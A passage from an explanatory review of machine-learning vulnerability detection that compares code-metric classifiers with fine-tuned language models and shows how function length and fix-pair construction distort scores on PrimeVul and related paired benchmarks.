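| CodeGen 2.5 | 7 billion | 18.57 ± 0.54 | 13.22 | 63.2 |
| LineVul | 125 million | 18.48 ± 1.23 | 11.68 | 68.4 |
| StarCoder 2 | 7 billion | 17.09 ± 0.41 | 12.46 | 72.3 |
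| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not public | 5.80 ± 0.83 | 2.56 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | not public | 5.31 ± 0.35 | 2.50 | 54.2 |
| Random guessing | – | 4.42 ± 0.19 | 2.33 | 50.2 |

By F1 and AUPRC, the metrics do as well as the best language models. By balanced accuracy, all five fine-tuned models beat them, and StarCoder 2 does so by ten points. Much of this disagreement probably comes from the thresholds. With 2.2% of test functions vulnerable, F1 and balanced accuracy together imply roughly these rates:

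| | Vulnerable functions caught | Safe functions flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code metrics | 28% | 3% | 16% |
| UniXcoder | 40% | 6% | 14% |
| StarCoder 2 | 56% | 11% | 10% |

The metrics classifier raises fewer alarms than the language models, and a larger share of its alarms are correct. On AUPRC, which covers all thresholds, it leads slightly, well within the margin of error. "On par" is therefore a fair description of the scores, although the classifiers behave quite differently at the thresholds they used. When only a very small share of false alarms is acceptable, all of them perform poorly, with the metrics classifier missing 90% of the vulnerable functions and the fine-tuned language models missing 92% to 94%.

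UniXcoder's F1 is close to the 21.4% that Ding and colleagues reported, so careless training does not explain the language models' poor results. But the comparison may slightly favour the metrics, since an automatic search tuned their classifier while the language models followed a fixed recipe. Ding and colleagues raised UniXcoder's F1 to 24.5% with an extra training objective that pushes apart the internal representations of vulnerable and safe functions. They used the original release, where the same detector would score higher because vulnerable functions are a little more common, so it's hard to say how much of that lead would remain.

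Weissberg and colleagues also trained the classifier on one metric at a time. With the number of local variables alone, it reached over 90% of its F1 with all 23 metrics, or at least 18.3%. That is higher than StarCoder 2's F1 and about level with LineVul's. Eight of the metrics alone gave more than 75% of the full set's F1. Removing any single metric from the full set made little difference.

They take this as a sign that the result does not depend on a few metrics that happened to work well. But most of the 23 metrics partly measure size, since a function with many local variables usually has many syntax-tree nodes, branches and return statements too. The finding could also mean only that each metric is easy to replace because the others carry the same information.

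Two older approaches did worse. Graph neural networks, which receive a map of how data and control flow through the function, reached 17.8% at most. Conventional scanning tools reached 14.2% with a threshold on each function's weighted warning count. That count also tends to grow with the length of the code, so this score may partly reflect size too.

### Four tests for shared information

Weissberg and colleagues suspected that the language models rely on simple statistics that are equivalent, but not necessarily identical, to the metrics. They tested four conditions that would have to hold if this were true.

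**The model must have information about the metrics.** A fine-tuned language model converts each function into an embedding, a list of numbers, and a small final component called the classification head computes the prediction from it. Weissberg and colleagues trained linear probes, here linear regressions, to predict each metric from the embedding, and scored them on the newer functions in the test set. They computed the metrics only from the code that fits into the model's input.

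Most metrics were easy to predict. The coefficient of determination, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For the number of syntax-tree nodes, R² was 0.91 for UniXcoder, 0.86 for PDBERT and 0.80 for CodeGen 2.5. This is an easy test, since almost any useful representation of a text probably reflects its length. It also cannot show that the model uses the information, because, as Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) note in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, what a probe can decode from a network's activations is not the same as what the network uses.

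If the code metrics contained information that the language models lack, a model with access to both should do better. To test this, Weissberg and colleagues attached the 23 metrics to the embeddings and retrained the classification heads. F1 changed by less than 0.14 points on average, much less than it varies between two training runs of the same model. They concluded that the metrics and the language models capture overlapping information.

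The weaker models' scores cast doubt on this. StarCoder 2 reaches 17.1% alone and the metrics reach 20.3%, so a combined classifier that made good use of its inputs should reach at least 20.3% even if the embedding contributed nothing. Unless the average hides a large gain for StarCoder 2, the combined classifier fell well short of that. The retrained head may have been bad at using 23 extra numbers alongside the hundreds or thousands in an embedding, in which case the lack of improvement is weak evidence about overlap. Even with a better head, a lack of improvement would show only that the metrics add nothing to the model, which could still have information that the metrics lack.

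**Predictions must correlate with the metrics.** They did for all five models, and most strongly for the metrics that the probes could predict well. The correlations were generally positive, but functions with more parameters got lower predictions. A perfect detector would probably pass this test too, because larger functions in PrimeVul are more often vulnerable, so correct answers also correlate with size.

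**Predictions must change when the metrics change.** Here Weissberg and colleagues wanted evidence of cause and effect. Ideally they would have altered one metric and left everything else alone, but this is impossible, since adding a loop also adds nodes and usually variables. Artificial edits might also produce code unlike anything in the training data. They used real edits instead:

1. For each function, find the commits before and after it in the project's history and apply them, which gives other versions of the same function.
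2. Compute Δ*y*, the change in the model's prediction from one version to the other, and Δμ, the changes in the 23 metrics.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts Δ*y* from Δμ, and call its output Δ*s*.
4. Measure how well Δ*s* matches Δ*y* over all the edits.

The measure is again the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − Σ(Δ*y* − Δ*s*)² / Σ(Δ*y* − mean Δ*y*)²

Suppose three edits change a model's prediction by 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, and the regression predicts changes of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The regression's squared errors sum to 0.02, and the squared differences between the actual changes and their mean of 0.1 sum to 0.08. R² is then 1 − 0.02/0.08 = 0.75, so the metrics explain three quarters of the variation in how the prediction changes.

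| | R² |
|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.42 |
| PDBERT | 0.38 |
| LineVul | 0.25 |
| CodeGen 2.5 | near 0 |
| StarCoder 2 | near 0 |

This is the best of the four tests because it compares versions of the same function, so lasting differences between projects or programming styles cannot produce the result, as they could with a plain correlation. For the three smaller models, a substantial part of the change in the prediction is associated with simple counts. Weissberg and colleagues add that the true dependence may be stronger, because a linear regression misses more complicated relationships.

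It is still weaker than a controlled intervention, because a real commit changes a function's content along with its metrics. A developer might add a loop that copies network data into a buffer. This increases the number of loops, nodes and pointer dereferences, and also creates a new opportunity for an overflow. A model that analysed the loop correctly would raise its prediction, but the regression would attribute the increase to the metrics. Weissberg and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden variable affecting both metrics and predictions could exaggerate the metrics' importance. Their institute's announcement, BIFOLD's *Why AI-based vulnerability detection isn’t as advanced as we thought…* (2026), describes strong indicators of causality for some models, which is closer to what the data support than the paper's statement that the predictions are "causally dependent".

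The effect of length can be tested in a controlled experiment. Bian and colleagues inserted unrelated comments into vulnerable functions, which leaves the program and nearly all of the 23 metrics unchanged. The predictions of four models, including UniXcoder, tended to rise. This is more direct evidence that such models rely on a surface feature. It also suggests that the feature may be text length, and that the metrics may explain the predictions partly because they correlate with it.

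### The larger models

CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2 passed the first three tests, but their R² on real edits was close to zero. They may analyse code in more sophisticated ways than the smaller models, or they may use simple features that are not among the 23, such as particular words. Weissberg and colleagues think simple features are more likely, because they would expect a model that analysed code more deeply to score clearly better, and these two do not.

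That argument is reasonable but assumes that a better analysis would score higher on this benchmark. If most flaws depend on code outside the function, as Risse and colleagues found in three other datasets, even a good analysis of the function alone may not raise the score much. A model can also attempt a more sophisticated analysis and do it badly. And an R² near zero could mean that the predictions change erratically from one version of a function to the next, since no set of features can explain noise.

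Some evidence suggests that larger models contain information about vulnerability beyond code length. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026) examines eight models on another dataset, in which vulnerable code is 20% longer on average. Linear probes could tell vulnerable from safe code with an AUROC of about 0.65, and removing the part of the activations that length could predict hardly changed this. The signal is weak, though, and could come from other surface features. A fine-tuned classifier might also ignore it. The behaviour of the two larger models on PrimeVul therefore remains unexplained.

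### A tie at a low score

An F1 of 20% is well above the 4.4% of random guessing but far from useful. About six in seven of the functions UniXcoder flags are not vulnerable, and it misses more than half of those that are. A tie at 20% is weak evidence that two classifiers use the same method, because they can reach that score by catching largely different functions, whereas a tie at 95% would require them to agree on most examples. A quick comparison of the functions each one catches would show how much they overlap.

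The low scores also make it hard to tell the models' limits from the task's. Weissberg and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics do well partly because the benchmark omits context that a more complex model could use. The comparison is good evidence that training these five models on isolated functions has gained little over counting variables, but much weaker evidence about what language models can do with code in general.

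The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o add little on that point. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the sample of 2,000 functions contains only about 44 vulnerable ones. Unlike the other classifiers, these two were not trained on PrimeVul's labels, so they could not learn that larger functions in it are more often vulnerable, which may partly explain their low scores. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, still do poorly when they judge PrimeVul functions one at a time.

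Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, says in the BIFOLD announcement that the results show recent progress in AI-based vulnerability detection comes less from the language models than from the tools and environments around them. That may be true, but the experiments did not test this, because they did not vary the tools or the environment. Every model received the text of one function, whereas a system that can search the whole project and run the code could check whether a caller ever passes the dangerous value.

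## Function length on PrimeVul and the scoring of fixed code

On PrimeVul, a function's token count alone predicts whether it is vulnerable nearly as well as a neural network does. Bian and colleagues ranked the test functions by token count, treating longer ones as more likely to be vulnerable, and reached an AUROC of 0.813. CodeBERT, which they fine-tuned on PrimeVul's 184,427 training functions, reached 0.836.

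The length rule does well because long functions in PrimeVul are vulnerable far more often than short ones. Bian and colleagues divided the training functions into five groups of about equal size and found that 0.27% of the functions in the shortest group (up to 79 tokens) were vulnerable, compared with 9.38% in the longest (661 tokens or more). Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) found in *SecCodePRM* that vulnerable functions average 1,508 tokens and safe ones 342 in the part of PrimeVul's training data that does not consist of fix pairs. In BigVul the averages are 720 and 256. Yu and colleagues left both sets out of their own training data because of these differences.

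### Comparing functions of the same length

To find out what a detector knows besides length, Bian and colleagues used a length-matched evaluation:

1. Pair each vulnerable test function with every safe one whose length is within about 5% of its own. A vulnerable function of 400 tokens is compared only with safe functions of 381 to 420 tokens. Formally, the natural logarithms of the two lengths may differ by at most 0.05.
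2. In each of the five length groups, compute the AUROC over these pairs alone.
3. Average the five results.

Length can hardly improve the resulting AUROC. The table also includes three other networks pre-trained on code and a bag-of-words model, which applies logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a probability) to TF-IDF weights for names and symbols.

| | Overall AUROC | Length-matched AUROC |
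|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.813 | 0.502 |
| Bag of words | 0.848 | 0.647 |
| CodeBERT | 0.836 | 0.670 |
| UniXcoder | 0.826 | 0.687 |
| CodeT5 | 0.837 | 0.683 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.834 | 0.710 |

The length rule falls from 0.813 to 0.502, which is chance, so the matching works. CodeBERT falls to 0.670, which is still 0.17 above chance, so it has learned something besides length even though it leads the length rule by only 0.023 on the overall measure. The bag of words has the best overall AUROC in the table and falls a little further than CodeBERT, to 0.647. A model that ignores word order can therefore do most of what CodeBERT does at equal length. Some of that performance may have little to do with security. For example, PrimeVul's training and test sets share projects, and the words in a function can reveal which project it comes from.

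The gap of 0.023 between CodeBERT and the bag of words at equal length is too small to show which is better. Each length group counts for a fifth of the average, however few vulnerable functions it contains. If the test set resembles the training set, the shortest group has about 14 of the 695 vulnerable functions, and moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top could change the average by about 0.014. Each network's figure also comes from a single training run.

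Among the safe test functions, CodeBERT's scores have a rank correlation of 0.85 with function length. As with the code metrics, this correlation alone doesn't prove that CodeBERT uses a shortcut. Comparing its scores on two versions of the same function is a better test.

### Repairs that raise the score

A fix usually adds code, such as a missing check. In PrimeVul's training set, 81.1% of fixes made the function longer. The increase is usually small. Yu and colleagues found that functions averaged 1,491 tokens before the fix and 1,528 after it. So although the longer of two unrelated functions is more likely to be vulnerable, the longer function in a fix pair is usually the repaired version.

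Bian and colleagues give an example from SerenityOS, an open-source operating system. A function that reads ZIP files did not properly check that the data fit in the buffer, and the fix added the missing checks. CodeBERT gave the fixed version a higher score than the vulnerable one, and only the fixed version triggered an alarm. The researchers call this fix reversal. To measure how common it is, they define PairRank as the percentage of fix pairs in which the vulnerable version gets the higher score, with ties counting as half:

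PairRank = 100% × (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Random scores give 50% on average. The length rule gets 13.6%, which follows directly from the test set's 564 pairs. The fix shortened the function in 64 of them, which the rule orders correctly, and left the length unchanged in 25, which are ties. That makes 76.5 out of 564. The bag of words gets 36.3%, and the four networks also do worse than random guessing:

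| Effect of the fix on length | Pairs | CodeBERT | UniXcoder | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 64 | 50.8% | 44.5% | 47.7% | 60.2% |
| Up to 2% longer | 176 | 48.9% | 53.7% | 56.0% | 51.4% |
| 2% to 5% longer | 89 | 43.8% | 39.3% | 49.4% | 41.0% |
| 5% to 15% longer | 119 | 34.9% | 34.5% | 38.2% | 36.6% |
| More than 15% longer | 91 | 25.8% | 28.0% | 31.9% | 19.2% |
| All pairs | 564 | 41.9% | 42.7% | 45.6% | 42.3% |

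Bian and colleagues call any PairRank below 50% severe. That seems strong for 45.6%, which is only slightly below the threshold, but the overall figures probably understate the problem. CodeBERT reads only the first 510 tokens of a function, and *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports that 64.9% of PrimeVul's vulnerable functions have more than 512. If the fix comes after the first 510 tokens, CodeBERT gets the same input for both versions, and the resulting tie pulls PairRank towards 50%.

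These ties may also explain part of the trend in the table, because a fix that changes the length by less than 2% is often a small edit to a very long function. The pairs in which the fix shortened the function fit the length explanation less well. A detector that followed length would rank the vulnerable version higher in nearly all of them, but three of the four networks do so in close to 50%. With only 64 pairs, some of them probably ties, this is weak evidence against the length explanation.

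### Separating content from length

A fix changes a function's content and its length at once. To separate the two effects, Bian and colleagues write a detector's score as *s*(*c*, *L*), where *c* is the content of the code and *L* the logarithm of its length. Let *c*⁺ and *L*⁺ belong to the vulnerable version, and *c*⁻ and *L*⁻ to the fixed one. The difference between the scores is

Δ = *s*(*c*⁺, *L*⁺) − *s*(*c*⁻, *L*⁻)

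Now add and subtract *s*(*c*⁺, *L*⁻), the score that the vulnerable code would get if it were as long as the fixed code:

Δ = [*s*(*c*⁺, *L*⁻) − *s*(*c*⁻, *L*⁻)] + [*s*(*c*⁺, *L*⁺) − *s*(*c*⁺, *L*⁻)]

The first bracket, the content term, compares the two versions at the same length. The second, the length term, compares the vulnerable code with itself at two lengths. Suppose the vulnerable version scores 0.30, the fixed version scores 0.36, and the vulnerable version scores 0.42 when lengthened to match the fixed one. The content term is 0.42 − 0.36 = 0.06, so at equal length the detector correctly scores the vulnerable version higher. But the length term is 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12, which brings the total to −0.06, so the detector scores the original vulnerable version lower than the fixed one.

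The algebra always holds, but the middle score, *s*(*c*⁺, *L*⁻), is hard to measure because the detector may react to whatever is added to lengthen the code as well as to the extra length.

### Padding the vulnerable version

Bian and colleagues measured the middle score by inserting comments. They used 133 pairs in which the fix lengthened the function, all changes lay within the first 500 tokens, and the padded versions still fit the networks' input. The comments were sentences from other, safe functions in the training set, excluding any that mentioned checks, errors, bounds, null pointers, safety or fixes.

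They inserted the comments only into the vulnerable version, where the fix belongs. If a fix had added 20 tokens, 20 tokens of comments made the two versions equally long, and 40 made the vulnerable version 20 tokens longer.

| PairRank | No padding | Equal length | Vulnerable version longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 12% | 83% | 91% |
| UniXcoder | 28% | 49% | 59% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 22% | 56% | 70% |
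| CodeT5 | 19% | 77% | 89% |

Without padding, PairRank is much lower here than on the full test set, partly because every fix is within the networks' input. Padding raised it from 12–28% to 59–91%, although it left the vulnerable code just as vulnerable. When Bian and colleagues compared the vulnerable version with a padded copy of it, CodeBERT gave the copy the higher score in almost every pair.

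As a control, they inserted the same comments into both versions, which preserved the difference in length. PairRank stayed between 20% and 33%, and they concluded that the rise came from the change in the length difference. However, the control would probably give the same result if comments raised the score for some reason unrelated to length, because adding them to both versions would largely cancel the effect.

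### Four kinds of filler

Varying the filler is a better way to separate the effect of length from that of content, and Bian and colleagues tried three other kinds: comments that a small language model wrote to suit the surrounding code, declarations of unused variables, and comments consisting only of hyphens. The table gives PairRank with enough filler to make the vulnerable version longer than the fixed one.

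| | No filler | Real comments | Generated comments | Unused variables | Hyphens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 12% | 91% | 71% | 72% | 45% |
| UniXcoder | 28% | 59% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 22% | 70% | 56% | 31% | 20% |
| CodeT5 | 19% | 89% | 89% | 62% | 92% |

If only the number of tokens mattered, every filler would have the same effect on a given network. The three kinds of comment do have nearly the same effect on CodeT5, but hyphens have no effect on GraphCodeBERT. Adding more unused variables even lowered GraphCodeBERT's PairRank, from 48% when the versions were equally long to 31% when the vulnerable one was longer.

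The networks do not measure length directly, so they probably respond to features that tend to increase with it, such as the number of different words. Each network seems to rely on a different mixture of these features. PairRank rose in 15 of the 16 combinations, so adding text generally raises the score, whatever the text contains. "Length" is a reasonable summary, but the experiment does not show that token count itself is the cause. The headline range of 59–91% comes from the filler with the largest effect on three of the four networks.

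The content term depends on the filler too. At equal length, CodeBERT ranks the vulnerable version first in 83% of pairs when the filler is real comments, but in only 28% when it is hyphens. The experiment therefore doesn't provide a single measure of how well CodeBERT recognises a fix when length is controlled.

In general, vulnerability detectors are sensitive to edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) applied 16 kinds of these edits to functions from Devign. The predictions of two other networks flipped in 49% of cases, about equally often in each direction. This instability could explain some of the differences between fillers, but not why scores nearly always go up.

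### CFVul

Bian and colleagues propose a method called CFVul to reduce fix reversal. It can be added to an existing network such as CodeBERT, and works as follows:

1. **Read the whole function.** Divide the function into overlapping windows of at most 128 tokens, and put its name, return type and parameters at the start of each. CodeBERT turns every window into a list of numbers, and a small trained component combines these lists into a weighted average, *z*.
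2. **Supply the length separately.** The final classifier *f* receives both *z* and the logarithm of the function's length. It learns from the usual labels, with the true lengths.
3. **Train on fix pairs.** Give both versions of a function the same length input, the average of their two log lengths, and penalise the classifier if the vulnerable version does not score higher. The penalty is ln(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the vulnerable version's score minus the fixed version's, before conversion to probabilities. It is 0.13 when *d* is 2, 0.69 when the scores are equal and 2.13 when *d* is −2.
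4. **Neutralise the length when scoring.** Replace the true length with each of 32 reference lengths, drawn once from the training set, and average the resulting probabilities. Every function gets the same 32 lengths.

Supplying the length in step 2 is meant to make the classifier take its information about length from this input, which step 4 can then hold constant to reduce length's influence. Two further penalties during training support the same aims. Once trained, CFVul needs only the function it is judging, not a fixed version of it.

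| | CodeBERT | CFVul | CFVul with true lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRank | 41.9% | 59.4% | 39.4% |
| Length-matched AUROC | 0.670 | 0.675 | 0.674 |
| Overall AUROC | 0.836 | 0.806 | 0.836 |
| F1 | 0.225 | 0.193 | 0.229 |

The last two columns show the same trained model with and without step 4. Using the true lengths restores the overall AUROC and F1 but brings back the reversal. With step 4, CFVul's overall AUROC is slightly below that of the length rule. This is a real loss only if size is a legitimate predictor of vulnerability. CFVul mainly removes a bias. The length-matched AUROC hardly changes, so CFVul is no better than CodeBERT at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones of the same length.

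Most of the improvement in PairRank comes from reading the whole function and training on pairs. PairRank with only these two parts reached 58.1%. Adding the separate length input and step 4 improved that figure little, but raised the length-matched AUROC from 0.632 to 0.675. Using each version's own length in step 3 instead of a common one made almost no difference (59.0%).

Training on pairs can also teach a classifier the opposite shortcut, which is to call the shorter version vulnerable. That rule alone would have a PairRank of 86.4% on this test set, far above CFVul's. Bian and colleagues check for this with the rank correlation between how much a fix lengthens a function and how much it raises the score. The correlation is +0.32 for CodeBERT and −0.05 for CFVul, so CFVul shows little sign of either shortcut. Multiplying the pair penalty's weight by 2.5 raised PairRank to 64.3%, but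 lowered the correlation to −0.23 and the length-matched AUROC to 0.600. Some of the additional pairs were probably ranked correctly only because the classifier had begun to give shorter versions higher scores.

CFVul does not remove the effect of padding either. It scored the version padded with real comments higher than the original in about three quarters of the 133 pairs, because the comments also affect *z*. With a single alarm threshold, set so that about 1% of safe functions would trigger it, 76% of CFVul's alarms were for functions in the longest of the five length groups. A separate threshold for each group reduced this to 24%.

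The method also raised PairRank to between 51.2% and 58.4% for the other three networks and for a model that combines CodeBERT with a graph of the code. On MegaVul, another dataset built from security fixes, PairRank rose from 42.9% to 53.7%, but F1 fell from 0.293 to 0.175.

### Why BigVul behaves differently

Without CFVul, CodeBERT had a PairRank of 60.2% on BigVul, and 82% for fixes that lengthened the function by more than 15%. Bian and colleagues suggest two reasons. Vulnerable functions in BigVul are 6.1 times as common in the longest group as in the shortest, compared with 34.2 times in PrimeVul, so a classifier gains less by relying on length. Also, 98% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's training set are accompanied by their fixed versions, labelled safe, compared with 78% in PrimeVul. A network trained on these pairs learns that the longer of two similar functions is usually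 the safe one.

The second property is not BigVul's own, because Bian and colleagues added the fixed versions themselves.

To test both explanations, they retrained CodeBERT on altered training sets and kept the test set unchanged. In one experiment, they deleted some of the shorter vulnerable functions, along with their fixed versions, to make vulnerability depend more strongly on length. In another, they removed all the fixed versions.

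| Training set | PairRank | PairRank, over 15% longer | F1 | Length-matched AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 60.2% | 82% | 0.572 | 0.890 |
| Stronger link between length and label | 52.7% | 61% | 0.559 | 0.884 |
| No fixed versions | 47.8% | 51% | 0.572 | 0.885 |
| Both changes | 45.3% | 44% | 0.571 | 0.886 |

Each change lowered PairRank, and removing the fixed versions was enough to bring it below 50%. F1 and the length-matched AUROC barely changed, so neither would have shown that CodeBERT had started to rank fixed code as more dangerous. A length-matched AUROC compares different functions, so a detector can score well on it while ranking the two versions of one function in the wrong order.

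The two properties do not fully explain CodeBERT's PairRank. ReVeal, a smaller dataset, is almost the same as BigVul on both, with a ratio of 7.0 and fixed versions for 94% of its vulnerable functions. Yet CodeBERT's PairRank on ReVeal is only 47.4%.

Trailing spaces may also reveal many of BigVul's labels, which could affect the result. While preparing the data, Bian and colleagues found that 59% of the functions changed by fixes had spaces at the ends of lines, compared with 2.3% of unchanged functions. If those shares hold for BigVul's 10,900 vulnerable functions and roughly 178,000 others, a rule that flags every function with trailing spaces would have an F1 of about 0.60, slightly higher than the 0.572 CodeBERT scored after the researchers removed the spaces.

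## Tests on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions

A paired test runs a detector on a vulnerable function and on the same function after its security fix. The detector gets credit only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one. Because the two versions share almost all their text, they also share most of the surface features that help on an ordinary benchmark, such as a project's typical names, its coding style and approximate function length. A detector that flags every long function will usually label both versions the same way and get no credit.

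### The early paired datasets

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, were, as far as they knew, the first to evaluate detectors this way. Devign records the commit behind each of its vulnerable functions, so they could fetch the repaired versions from FFmpeg and QEMU. The resulting dataset, VulnPatchPairs, has about 13,100 pairs. They tested six neural networks on it and measured accuracy over single functions:

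| | Devign test set | Pairs | Pairs, after training on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3% | 41.4% | 61.6% |
| CoTexT | 67.3% | 50.3% | 60.7% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5% | 34.2% | 59.6% |
| CodeBERT | 65.1% | 29.4% | 57.1% |
| VulBERTa | 63.9% | 52.7% | 60.2% |
| PLBart | 63.3% | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Average | 65.7% | 43.4% | 59.8% |

The middle column doesn't quite support their conclusion that the networks cannot distinguish vulnerable functions from fixed ones. A network that always gave both versions the same answer would score 50%, because it would be right about one function in every pair. CodeBERT's 29.4% means that it often flagged the fixed version and cleared the vulnerable one. Reversing its answers would give 70.6%, more than any of the six networks scored after training on pairs. Fix reversal caused by length may partly explain this, but the effect is very large for such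 small edits, so something else about the data may also contribute.

Many of the labels are also wrong. Ding and colleagues checked 50 functions labeled vulnerable in VulnPatchPairs and confirmed only 36%. Risse and Böhme checked 100 from Devign and confirmed 68, with nine undecided. If a function was never vulnerable, a perfect detector would label both versions safe and be marked wrong on that pair. It would therefore be marked right on only about 36% or 68% of pairs, depending on which audit is more accurate.

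PrimeVul, which has better labels, includes 5,480 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions that share at least 80% of their text. When Ding and colleagues introduced it in 2024, the five models they fine-tuned got both functions right in only 1.1% to 3.0% of the test pairs. The models labeled both versions safe in 84% to 88% of pairs, probably because only 3% of their training functions were vulnerable. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, got 12.9% of pairs right, while random guessing would get 22.7%. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the test is still in use. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) reports pairwise accuracy as a stricter measure than F1.

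### The fixed-rate null model

Random guessing is a poor standard for this test. To see why, take the four possible outcomes for a pair:

- **Correct:** the detector flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one.
- **Both flagged.**
- **Both cleared.**
- **Reversed:** the detector clears the vulnerable version and flags the fixed one.

Now imagine a detector that ignores the code and flags each function with probability *p*. To get a pair right, it must happen to flag the vulnerable version, which has probability *p*, and happen to clear the fixed one, which has probability 1 − *p*. To reverse the pair, it must clear the vulnerable version and flag the fixed one, and the probabilities are the same in the other order. This gives

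- correct = reversed = *p*(1 − *p*)
- both flagged = *p*²
- both cleared = (1 − *p*)²

A detector that flags functions at random gets 25% of pairs right if it flags half of them (*p* = 0.5) and 9% if it flags 90%. The difference between the correct and reversed rates is zero for every value of *p*. Cichoń and Dmitruk use this null model to judge language models and call the difference the net score.

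GPT-4 looks better by this measure. It reversed 8.3% of the PrimeVul pairs, so its net score was 4.6 points, against −2.0 for random guessing. With 564 pairs, 4.6 points is just outside the margin of error, so GPT-4 had probably learned a little about the difference between the versions. It got fewer pairs right than random guessing did because it so often gave both versions the same answer.

The net score *d* and the share of functions flagged, *p*, also determine the usual measures over single functions, since half the functions in a paired test are vulnerable:

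accuracy = (1 + *d*) / 2

F1 = (2*p* + *d*) / (1 + 2*p*)

The second formula follows from counting per pair. Each pair has one vulnerable function and produces 2*p* alarms on average, of which *p* + *d*/2 are correct. F1 is twice the number of correct alarms divided by the number of vulnerable functions plus the number of alarms. A detector that ignores the code has *d* = 0, so its F1 is 0.50 if it flags half of the functions and 0.67 if it flags them all.

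### Results for 68 models

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models through their providers' interfaces on six sets of pairs, including PrimeVul and VulnPatchPairs. They ran another 61 open models, with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, on one of the sets. This set pools 5,705 pairs from PrimeVul, other security fixes, and ARVO, a collection of flaws that researchers can reproduce by running the program. They gave each model one function at a time, asked three times, and took the majority answer. The table shows the seven models' results on 1,000 of the pooled pairs.

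| | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 0.628 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 12.6 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 0.590 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 0.672 |
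| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 0.524 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 2.6 | 0.608 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1, but it flagged both versions as vulnerable in 82% of pairs, and a program that flags every function would get almost the same F1. Across the 42 combinations of model and dataset, F1 has a rank correlation of 0.86 with the rate of flagging both versions and only 0.16 with the rate of correct pairs. The confidence interval for the second correlation runs from −0.16 to 0.46, so F1 may be unrelated to the rate of correct pairs.

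This follows from the formula for F1. The net scores in the table add between 0.01 and 0.09 to F1. Differences in how often the models flag a function matter more. If all seven had a net score of zero, their F1 would still range from 0.49 to 0.64. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that a function-level score measures a model's flag rate more than the model itself. This is true of F1 on balanced pairs, but not of accuracy, which depends only on the net score, or of F1 on the full PrimeVul, where a model that flags every function scores about 0.05.

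For 37 of the 68 models, the net score is statistically indistinguishable from zero. All 37 are open models with at most 36 billion parameters. The seven models in the table all score above zero. Specialized security training did not help much, since the seven open models that had it scored between −3 and +4 points. For most models, it also made little difference how much text the model could write before answering, or whether a fixed rule or another language model extracted its answer.

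The models differ from the null model in at least one way: their answers to the two versions of a function are usually not independent. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 63% of functions, so if its answers were independent, it would have flagged both versions in 40% of pairs and cleared both in 14%. It actually flagged both in 53% and cleared both in 27%. Nearly all the others (64 of the 68) also gave both versions the same answer more often than independent answers would.

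Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude from this that the text common to both versions determines the answer. That is fair for the weakest models but too strong for the best ones, which seldom give the two versions different answers but are usually right when they do. Claude Opus 4.8 gave different answers in 19.6% of pairs, and in 90% of those it flagged the vulnerable version. Among pairs where their answers differed, Grok 4.3 was right in 87% and Qwen3 8B in 65%.

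### The shorter-version rule

Pairs remove most surface features, but the rule that calls the shorter version vulnerable works about as well here as on PrimeVul's test pairs. The fixed version was the longer one in 87.5% of the 1,000 pairs, so the rule ranks that share correctly without reading the code. (Cichoń and Dmitruk also give 91% for this rule, which does not fit their count of 125 pairs with a longer vulnerable version.)

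A model that judges one function at a time can't apply the rule, because it has no second version to compare lengths with. It could flag every function below a certain length, but it would get a pair right only if that cutoff fell between the lengths of the two versions, which are usually close. The rule is a danger when researchers train a classifier on pairs, or when they score it by whether it ranks the vulnerable version higher. It could also help in tests that show both versions at once, as *TREAT* (2025) does with 200 pairs from PrimeVul, because a model could do well by picking the longer version as the repaired one.

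Cichoń and Dmitruk encountered this problem when they trained linear probes on the activations of open models to rank the two versions. For the six models they studied most closely, the probes ranked about 81% of pairs correctly. A bag-of-words model with TF-IDF weights reached 73%, and the language models' own answers reached 50% to 57%. All of these scored lower than the shorter-version rule, so Cichoń and Dmitruk split the results by length. The last row of the table overlaps with the others.

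| Pairs | Number | Linear probe | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths differ by under 5% | 564 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Lengths differ by 5% to 20% | 319 | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Lengths differ by more | 117 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| Fix removed code | 125 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

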